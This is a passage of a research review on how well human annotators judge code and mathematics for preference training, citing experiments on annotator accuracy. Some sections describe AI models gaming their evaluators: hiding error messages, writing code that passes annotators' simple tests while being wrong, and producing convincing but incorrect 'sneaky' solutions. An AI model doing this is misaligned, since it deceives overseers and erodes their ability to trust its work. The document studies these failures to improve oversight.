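In the median pair, annotators favour the wrong answer 65% of the time, which is above the limit of one half. A developer might not notice this, because the average error rate can look acceptable. If the correct answer is better presented as often as the wrong one, annotators are right in 58% of mixed pairs, and the average error rate is 42%. Applying the corrected loss with $\varepsilon = 0.42$ would make the result for this pair worse, because it would treat the votes for Answer A as mostly noise and push Answer B's score higher than ordinary training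 would.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement rates do not reveal such errors either. If two annotators each match a shared standard with probability $a$, independently of one another, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Agreement of 65%, in the middle of the range usually given for preference labels, corresponds to $a \approx 0.77$. If the annotators' shared standard is correctness, their labels are 77% accurate, but the standard may instead be presentation. Annotators who choose the better presented answer 77% of the time would also agree 65% of the time, and if presentation were unrelated to correctness, their labels would carry zero bits about correctness.

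Agreement rates put limits on annotators' accuracy. If annotators are interchangeable, vote independently and agree on 65% of mixed pairs, their average accuracy on those pairs must be between about 23% and 77%. Higher agreement widens this range, and annotators who all miss the same bug agree perfectly but are wrong every time. These limits are hard to apply to published agreement rates, which rarely separate mixed pairs from other pairs.

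Wang and colleagues assumed that human choices are a noisy version of underlying truths. Their ten reward models' scores contradicted about a quarter of Anthropic's labels, and they sorted the training pairs by how strongly the scores agreed with the label. Training on the fifth with the least agreement made a reward model worse at predicting the validation labels, and training on the next fifth left it at about chance. They then reversed or softened the doubtful labels. GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so better predictions show closer agreement with GPT-4's version of the labels, not necessarily greater correctness. Like NVIDIA's filtering, changing the doubtful labels could also override the few annotators who found a bug that most had missed.

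### What the annotator observed

An annotator can only report what they have been able to learn. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If correctness $C$ affects the label $L$ only through the annotator's observations $O$, then

$$I(C; L) \le I(C; O),$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI systems that revise their own work, uses the same inequality to argue that further review adds no information about the correct result unless it brings in outside evidence, such as a test outcome.

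*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a simple example from mathematics. A solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possibilities. A judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. Longer grading instructions don't help the judge tell the two apart if they refer only to the final answer.

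The same applies to an annotator who looks only at tests that both median functions pass. A hundred annotators running those tests would learn no more than one would, but a second annotator who tried `[1, 3, 5, 7]` would find out which function is wrong.

But annotators usually see the whole program, and for a short function the text and the specification together determine whether it is correct. The data processing inequality therefore allows a perfect label, but the annotator still has to work out whether the code is correct. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this distinction with encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. For an observer with limited computing power, processing can create usable information, so the inequality no longer holds. Running a function does this by turning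 code that annotators can read but not fully evaluate into an output they can compare with the right one. Checking a proof carefully also creates usable information.

### Training on what looks good

Errors in what annotators believe also affect what a model learns to do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF when annotators see only part of a model's behaviour. In their theory, the annotator sees an observation $o$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the behaviour $s$ behind it, and values the observation at the average true value $G(s)$ under that belief:

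$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s), \qquad P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(k\,[\bar{G}(o) - \bar{G}(o')]\big).$$

The constant $k$ measures how consistently the annotator chooses the option with the higher believed value. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if they depended on $G$ itself. If each behaviour always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited labels therefore optimises $\bar{G}$, which is how good the behaviour looks to the annotator.

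The paper defines two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the truly best behaviour. In "deceptive inflation", the model looks better while annotators overestimate it more. In "overjustification", annotators underestimate the model less, but it achieves less of what they value. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. The paper proves that if the best-looking behaviour looks better than the truly best behaviour but is actually worse, the model that RLHF favours must show at least one of these failures.

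Both deceptive inflation and overjustification could occur with the median functions. Suppose a correct function is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and annotators are 70% sure of Answer A and 90% sure of Answer B. A model that switches from A to B raises its apparent value from 0.7 to 0.9 while its true value falls from 1 to 0, which is deceptive inflation. If the model instead keeps Answer A and adds a long justification, annotators become 95% sure, but the justification takes reading time worth 0.1 to the user. The result is overjustification, with the apparent value rising from 0.7 to 0.85 and the true value falling from 1 to 0.9.

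In the paper's two examples, an agent installs software and an annotator reads the log. In the first, the agent can hide error messages, and RLHF rewards this if the annotator rarely suspects it. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, and an annotator who distrusts the lack of a message pushes the agent towards long logs that the annotator would rather not read. In simulations, the agent's behaviour changed at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted, with four exceptions in the second example. In an early real case, which OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

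Lang and colleagues note that an annotator who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, would make no error on average, though they call this case unrealistic. Such an annotator would know, for example, how often the model's well-commented functions fail, and would discount the comments accordingly.

A developer could instead try to correct for the annotators' beliefs. The researchers show that some uncertainty about $G$, which they call the ambiguity, can remain even with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of those beliefs, because different values of $G$ can produce identical choices. This ambiguity arises in the example with hidden errors but not in the one with long logs. In four simulated tests, a method that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found the best behaviour three times, and ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attribute one of the three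 successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that test. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the annotator's beliefs lead only to small mistakes about $G$.

The theory assumes that people average over complete sequences of events, which the researchers call unrealistic. It also assumes that choices follow the logistic formula, which they consider optimistic, so real annotators may do worse. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces the sequences with beliefs about a few features. This suits code and mathematics better, because it allows for an annotator who sees everything and is still wrong. One of the paper's examples is a person who has a complete proof but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct.

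In their version, the ambiguity disappears if annotators' beliefs vary enough to separate the features. Suppose annotators believe that every well-presented function is correct and every badly presented one is wrong. Someone who gives correctness a weight of 0.4 and presentation a weight of 1 then makes the same choices as someone who gives correctness a weight of 1.4 and presentation a weight of 0, even though the first would prefer Answer B and the second Answer A if both knew about the bug. Pairs with obvious bugs would distinguish the two people. If both functions were plainly broken and only one had comments, only the first person would prefer the commented one.

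This still requires a developer to know what annotators believed about each answer. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify these beliefs exactly. They propose approximating them using the internal features of large AI models, but have not tested this. The correction would also apply only to mistaken beliefs. If annotators actually value presentation at 1 and correctness at 0.4, a perfect correction would still give Answer B the higher score.

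## Experiments on how well people judge code

The best evidence that people can tell a correct program from an incorrect one comes from CodePrefBench, a benchmark from Amazon researchers described in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Eighteen software developers compared pairs of Python functions. In 660 of the pairs, one function passed a thorough test suite and the other failed it. Three developers judged each pair, and their majority vote scored 84.9%.

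Two-thirds of the developers had degrees in computer science, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. They took 6.8 minutes on average to produce each correctness label. Their notes suggest that they spent some of this time testing the functions by hand.

The score counts a pair without a winner as half right, and the margin printed beside it (±9.4 points) is half the share of such pairs. The vote therefore picked the correct function in about 75.5% of pairs, the wrong one in 5.7% and neither in 18.8%. When it picked a function, it was right about 93% of the time. The vote carries about 0.51 bits per mixed pair if undecided pairs are recorded as ties, but about 0.39 if a coin toss settles them, which is a good argument for letting annotators declare ties.

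Most preference data has only one label per pair, and one label is less accurate than a vote. If each developer picks the correct function with probability $q$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

This equals 0.849 when $q$ is about 0.755. A single developer would then be right about 75% of the time, and their label would carry about 0.2 bits. The estimate is rough because it ignores ties. It may also be low, because the developers probably made mistakes on the same difficult pairs. In that case the vote corrected fewer mistakes, and each developer was right more than 75% of the time.

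The developers also judged which of two functions ran faster and which was more secure, with worse results.

| Question | Score of the vote | Pairs without a winner | Average time per label | Labels with "very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 6.8 minutes | 31.8% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | About 9 minutes | 11.3% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | About 9 minutes | 19.2% |

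In each security pair, an automated analyser had found a vulnerability in only one version. The developers rarely chose the vulnerable version, but they usually called the two equally secure. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three questions, and they were very confident more often about security than about efficiency, which they judged better. Keeping only the labels that annotators felt confident about would therefore have kept many of these mistaken ties.

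### Limits of the 85% figure

The score probably overstates how well the same developers would judge ordinary preference data. The functions were short because the problems were basic Python exercises from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. People wrote all the correct functions and a language model wrote all the incorrect ones, so developers could have used style as a clue, which they can't do when models write both answers.

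CodePrefBench also removes comments by default, on the grounds that they should not affect correctness. Without comments, Answer B, the wrong median function, would have lost much of its appeal. However, some of the easiest exercises supplied no pairs because no model had got them wrong, which made the task harder.

Liu and colleagues also collected labels that were closer to ordinary preferences. They took 309 harder problems, had the model DeepSeek V2 write solutions, and asked developers which of two solutions they would use, letting them skip ties. Only 145 pairs received preferences that did not conflict. Ties and the harder problems may explain part of the loss, so it doesn't measure the effect of the question alone.

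Careful labelling of this kind is also expensive. Averaged over all three questions, each pair took 23.4 minutes of developers' time, which the researchers valued at \$6.10 at California's minimum wage. The developers' vote on correctness scored higher than every language model tested, the best of which scored 68.9%. Those models were from 2024, and later ones may well beat the vote.

### Bugs in ChatGPT's answers

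OpenAI tested the contractors who help train ChatGPT, using harder material and allowing much more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied whether a language model could help people find errors in code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques, and compared these with the contractors' own.

OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, so that the location of each error was known, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly. Another contractor then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the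 code, consult manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

Even so, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. The next was missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the last was that some of the bugs were hard to spot. They added that some people would surely beat the models, but that these contractors were representative of the ones OpenAI used.

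This doesn't translate directly into accuracy on mixed pairs. A reviewer who stops after two comments may miss the inserted bug, whereas an annotator choosing between two answers needs to find only one decisive fault. The researchers call their measure of human performance somewhat indirect. The inserted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to catch than the errors ChatGPT made by itself. However, the contractors had selected them partly because a model had missed them, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

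### What critiques added

OpenAI also used naturally occurring errors. These came from answers that an earlier annotator had marked down, noting a clear problem. Because a person had already caught each error, they were easier for people to find. Contractors still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 62.8% of the time.

In another condition, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The resulting critiques beat unassisted human ones 60.4% of the time and covered the serious problems more fully. Contractors often deleted one of the model's comments and less often added their own. The deletions mattered because CriticGPT often reported nonexistent bugs or complained about trivia. Unassisted people did this much less, and assisted contractors fell in between.

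People working alone therefore missed more bugs but imagined fewer. Either error can make a preference label wrong, since an annotator may overlook a bug in the wrong answer or imagine one in the right answer. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between the two errors produces the best labels. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but warn that critics might introduce new systematic errors.

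Judging the critiques was difficult too. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed noticeably more when they could check them against a description of a known bug.

### Choosing between contest solutions

An appendix to the same paper describes an experiment much closer to preference labelling. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt hard, contest-style programming problems many times, until they had one solution to each that passed the test suite and one that failed. Contractors from the same pool then had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution, without being able to run either.

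Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. Showing them a critique of each solution made only a small, statistically insignificant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic, an early version of the model, had too little computing power for the task, because it got a single attempt at each critique, while finding a correct solution had taken many samples.

They also found that with enough samples they could assemble pairs that people struggled to tell apart. This matters for RLHF because if a model can produce wrong programs that people can't distinguish from right ones, a reward based on people's choices does little to penalize them.

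### Answers that annotators had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, using only answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor concluded that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

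The comparison suggests that the first annotators missed real problems and that a second person working alone would miss many of them again. But the two percentages have different bases, since the 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, not to all answers rated flawless. Some contractors may also have believed a wrong critique. Most of these answers contained no code, so the result is better evidence of how thorough annotators are in general than of how well they judge programs.

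### Programs that pass the tests people write

ChatGPT had itself been trained on human ratings, but none of these experiments compared how accurately people judged a model's output before and after such training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on reading comprehension and programming to study what happens after a model is trained to satisfy human judgement, or something like it.

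For the programming half, they used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. They hired 20 annotators, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept the ten who neither worked carelessly nor pasted in answers from ChatGPT during a trial period. Each annotator saw a problem and one program, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could write and run tests. Annotators earned more for correct decisions, up to \$9 if they answered with full confidence.

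A pilot study showed that the students relied heavily on testing but wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, with simple inputs. Their verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the result of the full test suite and at 0.59 with whether the program passed the suite's two simplest tests. Different students' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

If the students' mistakes had been independent given whether a program was correct, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about $0.49^2 = 0.24$. The observed correlation was 0.63, so the students tended to accept the same wrong programs or reject the same right ones. Averaging their votes would have removed only part of the error.

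The researchers then designed a reward to imitate this habit. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, meaning the ones that most of the original model's programs passed, and 0 otherwise. They used this reward to train DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, with the same type of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They did not train a reward model on preference labels because they had too few human evaluations of programs. The programming result therefore shows the effect of optimising against a plausible imitation of hasty testing, but not whether a reward model trained on real labels would learn the same imitation.

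After this training, students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The false positive rate (the share of incorrect programs that students accepted) rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort does not explain the change. Nine of the ten made more mistakes with the trained model's programs, though with so few people the result is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). They seem to have remained cautious, because when they accepted a wrong program, they mostly reported 75% confidence rather than 100%.

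### How the wrong programs got through

Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, incorrect programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests. In one example, a program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. It would have had about a one in 200 chance of passing four tests drawn at random from the full suite. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it is probably extreme, but it shows how unrepresentative simple inputs can be.

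The programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students who could not follow the logic relied on tests instead, and the model had learned to write programs that passed those tests. In the median example, by contrast, Answer B gains approval because it is easier to read.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students habitually looked for. One problem was to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. A student quickly rejected the original model's program because it looked up earlier positions in the list that might not exist. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't make that mistake and passed all five of the student's tests.

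Wen and colleagues also trained a model against the full test suites. Its programs were correct more often after training, and students' false positive rate rose much less than with the weak reward. This supports their explanation that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### The dispute about this experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the reported effect may come from errors in the training setup. Their most serious objections concern the reading-comprehension experiments, where they failed to replicate one result after fixing what they considered bugs. They did not repeat the studies with human annotators.

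For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which affected roughly a third of the problems. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which might teach the model to write dense code that is hard for people to check. So part of the loss of readability could come from this limit rather than from pressure to win approval.

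In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics add that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replied on the same page that truncation is common in popular training software, and they stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The model trained against the full test suites probably had the same length limits. If so, those limits alone can't explain why students accepted so many more wrong programs from the other model. However, the size of the effect remains uncertain, and no one seems to have independently repeated the programming study with people.

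The critique does not affect the results from before training, which matter more for the quality of labels. Students misjudged 31.3% of the original model's programs. When Chandna and colleagues tested the original model, about 35% of its programs were correct, which they describe as close to Wen's figure. An annotator who rejected every program without reading it would therefore have been right about 65% of the time, only slightly less often than the students, who were right 69% of the time. The students' verdicts still contained information, because the students accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones.

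### People reviewing code from newer models

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Current systems write longer and more reliable code, and the remaining errors in it are probably harder to find. Research from 2026 examines how people review such code, but little of it checks their verdicts against ground truth.

An exception is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), which tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program. For a function that computes the median, a model might assert that the result is always one of the numbers in the list, which is true for lists of odd length but false for `[1, 3, 5, 7]`. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with about the same confidence in both cases. They tended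 to accept assertions, much like the students who accepted wrong programs.

The experiment also varied the natural-language explanations that came with the assertions. Low-quality explanations reduced the odds of an accurate judgement by about 40% and made programmers more confident. Preference labels usually concern answers that mix code with explanation, so this result may apply to them more directly than CodePrefBench's results on bare functions do.

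Knowing that a model wrote the code may not help people judge it much better. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. The researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model, although people had written all of the code. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But the distances their eyes jumped, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. The study did not measure how many bugs the reviewers found.

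Records from software projects also suggest that people put some extra effort into reviewing AI-generated code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on code written by people. The extra rounds could mean more careful checking or just more problems to discuss.

Even expert verdicts on code are noisy. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes proposed by AI systems and said whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these.

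The main result reported in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* is that the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Not all of these refusals count as errors in the tests, because maintainers could refuse a change for poor quality as well as for failing at its main purpose or breaking other code.

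People increasingly share code review with machines or leave it to them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) analyses 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of these, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People may have looked at changes without commenting, so the records may understate human oversight. Still, they suggest that people's unaided judgments of agents' code are becoming less common, and therefore harder to study outside experiments.

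AI reviewers have improved since CriticGPT. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on real bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged into the project. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging, which had got past whatever checks the projects made beforehand. But the benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how many bugs both people and models miss.

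### Difficulty, time, execution and expertise

Accuracy varies widely between these experiments, and it's tempting to explain the differences by the conditions.

| Experiment | Annotators | Task | Time | Could run code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Developers, three per pair | Pick the correct short function | 6.8 minutes on average | Some tested by hand | 84.9% by vote |
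| McAleese and colleagues, inserted bugs | Contractors, median of five years' Python | Review one answer | Median of about 50 minutes | Yes | Caught fewer bugs than models |
| McAleese and colleagues, contest problems | Same pool | Pick the passing solution | 20-minute limit | No | Accuracy fell with difficulty |
| Wen and colleagues | Ten students | Accept or reject one program | 10-minute limit | Yes | 68.7% before training, 54.3% after |

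But each row differs from the others in several ways at once. Judging one program is also a different task from choosing between two. An annotator who doubts both programs can still pick the one they doubt less, whereas an annotator who sees only one must decide how much doubt is enough to reject it.

Difficulty is the best-supported cause, because accuracy in the contest experiment fell as the problems got harder, while the annotators and the time limit stayed the same and the code was never run. The tasks in real preference data, such as the long coding conversations in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, are probably harder than CodePrefBench's.

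The evidence on time is weaker, since none of these experiments gave people different amounts of time for the same programs. Wen's students used about nine of their ten minutes on average, so the limit may have stopped some of them from testing further. Yet OpenAI's reviewers took 50 minutes and still missed many bugs, partly because they wrote short reviews. Extra time presumably helps only if annotators use it to check something new. Wen and colleagues suggest that anonymous users of public comparison sites may spend only about a minute on a judgement. These users are probably less accurate than the developers who spent nearly seven minutes on a short function.

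Running the code helps only when the inputs expose the error. The students' simple tests were useful for judging the original model's programs, because the wrong ones usually failed the first test. They were much less useful for a model that had been trained to pass similar tests. Participants in the contest experiment couldn't run the solutions, but there was no matching group that could, so the experiment can't show how much this lowered accuracy.

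Expertise probably matters most when recognising the error takes special knowledge. The developers who judged code for CodePrefBench saw no difference between most secure and vulnerable functions, and OpenAI's reviewers missed bugs that depended on unfamiliar libraries. General programming experience may help less. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that both novices and experts struggle to detect errors in model-written code. Hiring someone who knows the relevant library or type of vulnerability may therefore improve a label more than hiring someone with a few more years of Python experience.

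## Experiments on how well people judge mathematics

Annotators can't run an ordinary mathematical argument the way they can run code. They can check the reasoning or, if the correct answer is known, compare the final answer with it. These two checks catch different errors, as a short derivation shows.

### A lost solution

Suppose a user asks for every real number $x$ that satisfies $x^2 - 2x = 3x - 6$, and a model writes:

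$$
\begin{aligned}
x^2 - 2x &= 3x - 6 \\
x(x-2) &= 3(x-2) \\
x &= 3
\end{aligned}
$$

The model's answer also includes a correct check that both sides equal 3 when $x = 3$. But the last line divides both sides by $x - 2$, which is valid only if $x$ isn't 2. When $x = 2$, both sides of the original equation are 0, so 2 is also a solution. The division removes it, and the final line doesn't show that a solution is missing. Substituting 3 confirms that 3 is a solution, but not that it is the only one.

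An annotator whose answer key lists 2 and 3 would see the mistake without following the algebra. If the question had asked for the largest solution, the same three lines would have reached the right answer, and the key would have made the annotator more confident in a faulty argument. If the task had been to prove that every solution is at least 2, there would have been no answer to look up. That claim is true, and the derivation appears to prove it because 3 is at least 2, so an annotator would find the error only by questioning the division.

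Some models often reach the right answer with a wrong argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* reports that OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its accuracy on competition problems with known final answers when expert judges also required a correct proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8%. An annotator who checked only final answers against an answer key would therefore have accepted many more bad arguments from o3 than from Gemini.

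### School problems in 45 seconds

The largest experiment with non-specialists comes from OpenAI. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people could check a model's solutions to grade-school word problems. Seventy-five contractors saw one solution at a time and had 45 seconds to decide whether it was correct. They could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and had to guess if they ran out of time. OpenAI paid them for completing tasks, not for being right, and did not tell them how they had done.

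Each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers left out problems that a model always or never solved, and removed four contractors whose verdicts were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This left 15,983 judgements. Removing such contractors raises the average accuracy, and a developer who buys labels but has no ground truth couldn't easily identify them.

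The contractors reliably distinguished correct from incorrect solutions from the initial model, which had learned from a variety of mathematical texts, including derivations written by people. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. After this training, the model solved more problems, but the contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve. Its solutions had become longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

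This reward did not imitate human approval, unlike the one in Wen's programming study. A model's answers can therefore become harder to judge even when the model isn't rewarded for misleading people.

One weakness of the accuracy figures is that contractors had to judge the whole solution, but their judgments were scored only against the final answer. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a bad step would have been marked wrong if the final answer was correct. This is probably rare for simple word problems, but the same scoring would be less reliable for harder mathematics.

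Kirchner and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to check. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using known answers and the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained the large model to play two roles, a "helpful" one that wrote correct solutions the verifier found convincing, and a "sneaky" one that wrote convincing but incorrect solutions. They repeated this for several rounds, training each new verifier on solutions from the previous rounds.

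Contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the initial model's solutions, even though the model by then solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers.

The sneaky solutions became harder to judge. In one from a later round, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs \$50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and puts each flatmate's share at \$100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes \$75. The other steps are correct, and the rounding makes the wrong quotient look harmless.

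The only evidence about people's accuracy on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy was fairly high at first but fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and the researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) presents a later method that uses a separate model to rewrite finished solutions so they are easier to verify, but it leaves tests with people to future work.

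### Step labels from people who know the answer

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI gave a different group of annotators much more help. The annotators labelled individual steps of solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset considerably harder than grade-school arithmetic. They marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The researchers showed them the correct final answer to help them resolve their own misunderstandings, but did not show them a reference solution because it might have biased them towards one method.

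For most of the project, candidates could join only if they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a screening test of 30 solutions. The researchers had already marked the steps in these solutions that could reasonably be called incorrect. Afterwards, each of ten batches contained another 10 to 20 such problems, placed at random. The researchers used the results to remove annotators whose quality had slipped and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

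This is far more checking than Anthropic or OpenAI described for their early preference data, but the entry test was not very strict. If each of the 30 questions is scored as agreement or disagreement, someone who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has about a 28% chance of passing, and someone who would agree 60% of the time has about a 4% chance. The continuing checks were therefore important, because they could catch annotators who had passed by luck.

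Having the correct final answer also changed the annotators' task. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, and in the main phase only 13.2% of solutions ended correctly. Annotators therefore usually knew that a solution contained a mistake and had to find the first one. In the derivation above, an annotator who knew that the answers were 2 and 3 would look for the line where 2 disappeared and soon reach the division. An annotator choosing between two answers without a key would not have this reason to keep looking.

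The finished dataset contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), later work reduced the cost of human step labels by estimating them from outcomes, such as how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step.

### Students who accept false proofs

Researchers in mathematics education have studied people's judgements of proofs for much longer. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) spent about an hour interviewing each of eight undergraduates who were taking an introductory course on mathematical proof. The students read four arguments for the theorem that if $n^2$ is divisible by 3, then so is $n$. Only one of the arguments was a proof.

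Of the students' 32 first verdicts, 15 (46%) were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were unsure. Someone who rejected all four arguments without reading them would have been right 75% of the time. The students did worst on an argument that begins by assuming that $n^2$ is a multiple of 3 and then writes $n = 3m$, which is what it is meant to prove. Four students accepted it at first, two rejected it and two were unsure.

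By the end of the interviews, the students were right in 26 cases (81%). The interviewer, who also taught their course, had asked questions that made them think further but never told them whether an argument was a proof. The students had also seen all four arguments and could compare them. How much each factor helped is unknown, but an annotator working alone would not have an interviewer's questions.

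Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared 18 first-year mathematics students with 12 research-active mathematicians. They used the same four arguments and two more, set no time limit, and tracked participants' eye movements. Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. The validity of the other three, including the one Selden and Selden considered a proof, was open to dispute.

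| Argument | Status | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with faulty algebra | Clear mistake | 0 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3, by contradiction | Disputable | 7 | 11 |
| Divisibility by 3, with the main step unexplained | Disputable | 5 | 4 |
| Divisibility by 3, assuming the conclusion | Clear mistake | 0 | 11 |
| Integral of $1/x$, by taking a limit | Disputable | 6 | 11 |
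| Infinitely many primes of the form $4k+1$ | Clear mistake | 0 | 8 |

The students judged the three arguments with clear mistakes to be valid 52% of the time, and the mathematicians never did. One mistake the students missed is in the argument about primes, which relies on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. The theorem is true, so testing its conclusion on examples would never expose the error.

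The mathematicians did better than the students even though both groups looked at each argument for roughly two minutes, and the difference in their total reading time was not statistically significant. The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often. Inglis and Alcock think they were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from the last. A reader who did this with the derivation above would have to ask what justifies removing $x - 2$.

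### Mathematicians who disagree

The mathematicians all agreed about the clear mistakes. On each of the disputable arguments, two mathematicians picked at random from the group would have agreed less than half the time.

Some of their objections concerned style. One mathematician rejected the proof by contradiction because its parts were in the wrong order and its author hadn't explained them. Other objections were mathematical. The argument about $1/x$ uses properties of $e$, and one mathematician wanted to know how its author had defined the exponential and the logarithm, since some of those properties might depend on the result being proved. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some mathematicians may have overlooked problems that others found, or that mathematicians may not share a single standard of validity, in which case even perfect attention would not make them agree.

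Weber (2008) found a similar pattern when he asked eight mathematicians to think aloud about Selden and Selden's four arguments. Most finished all four in under ten minutes. One rejected the proof by contradiction because of its awkward opening, and the mathematicians disagreed about the argument with the unexplained step.

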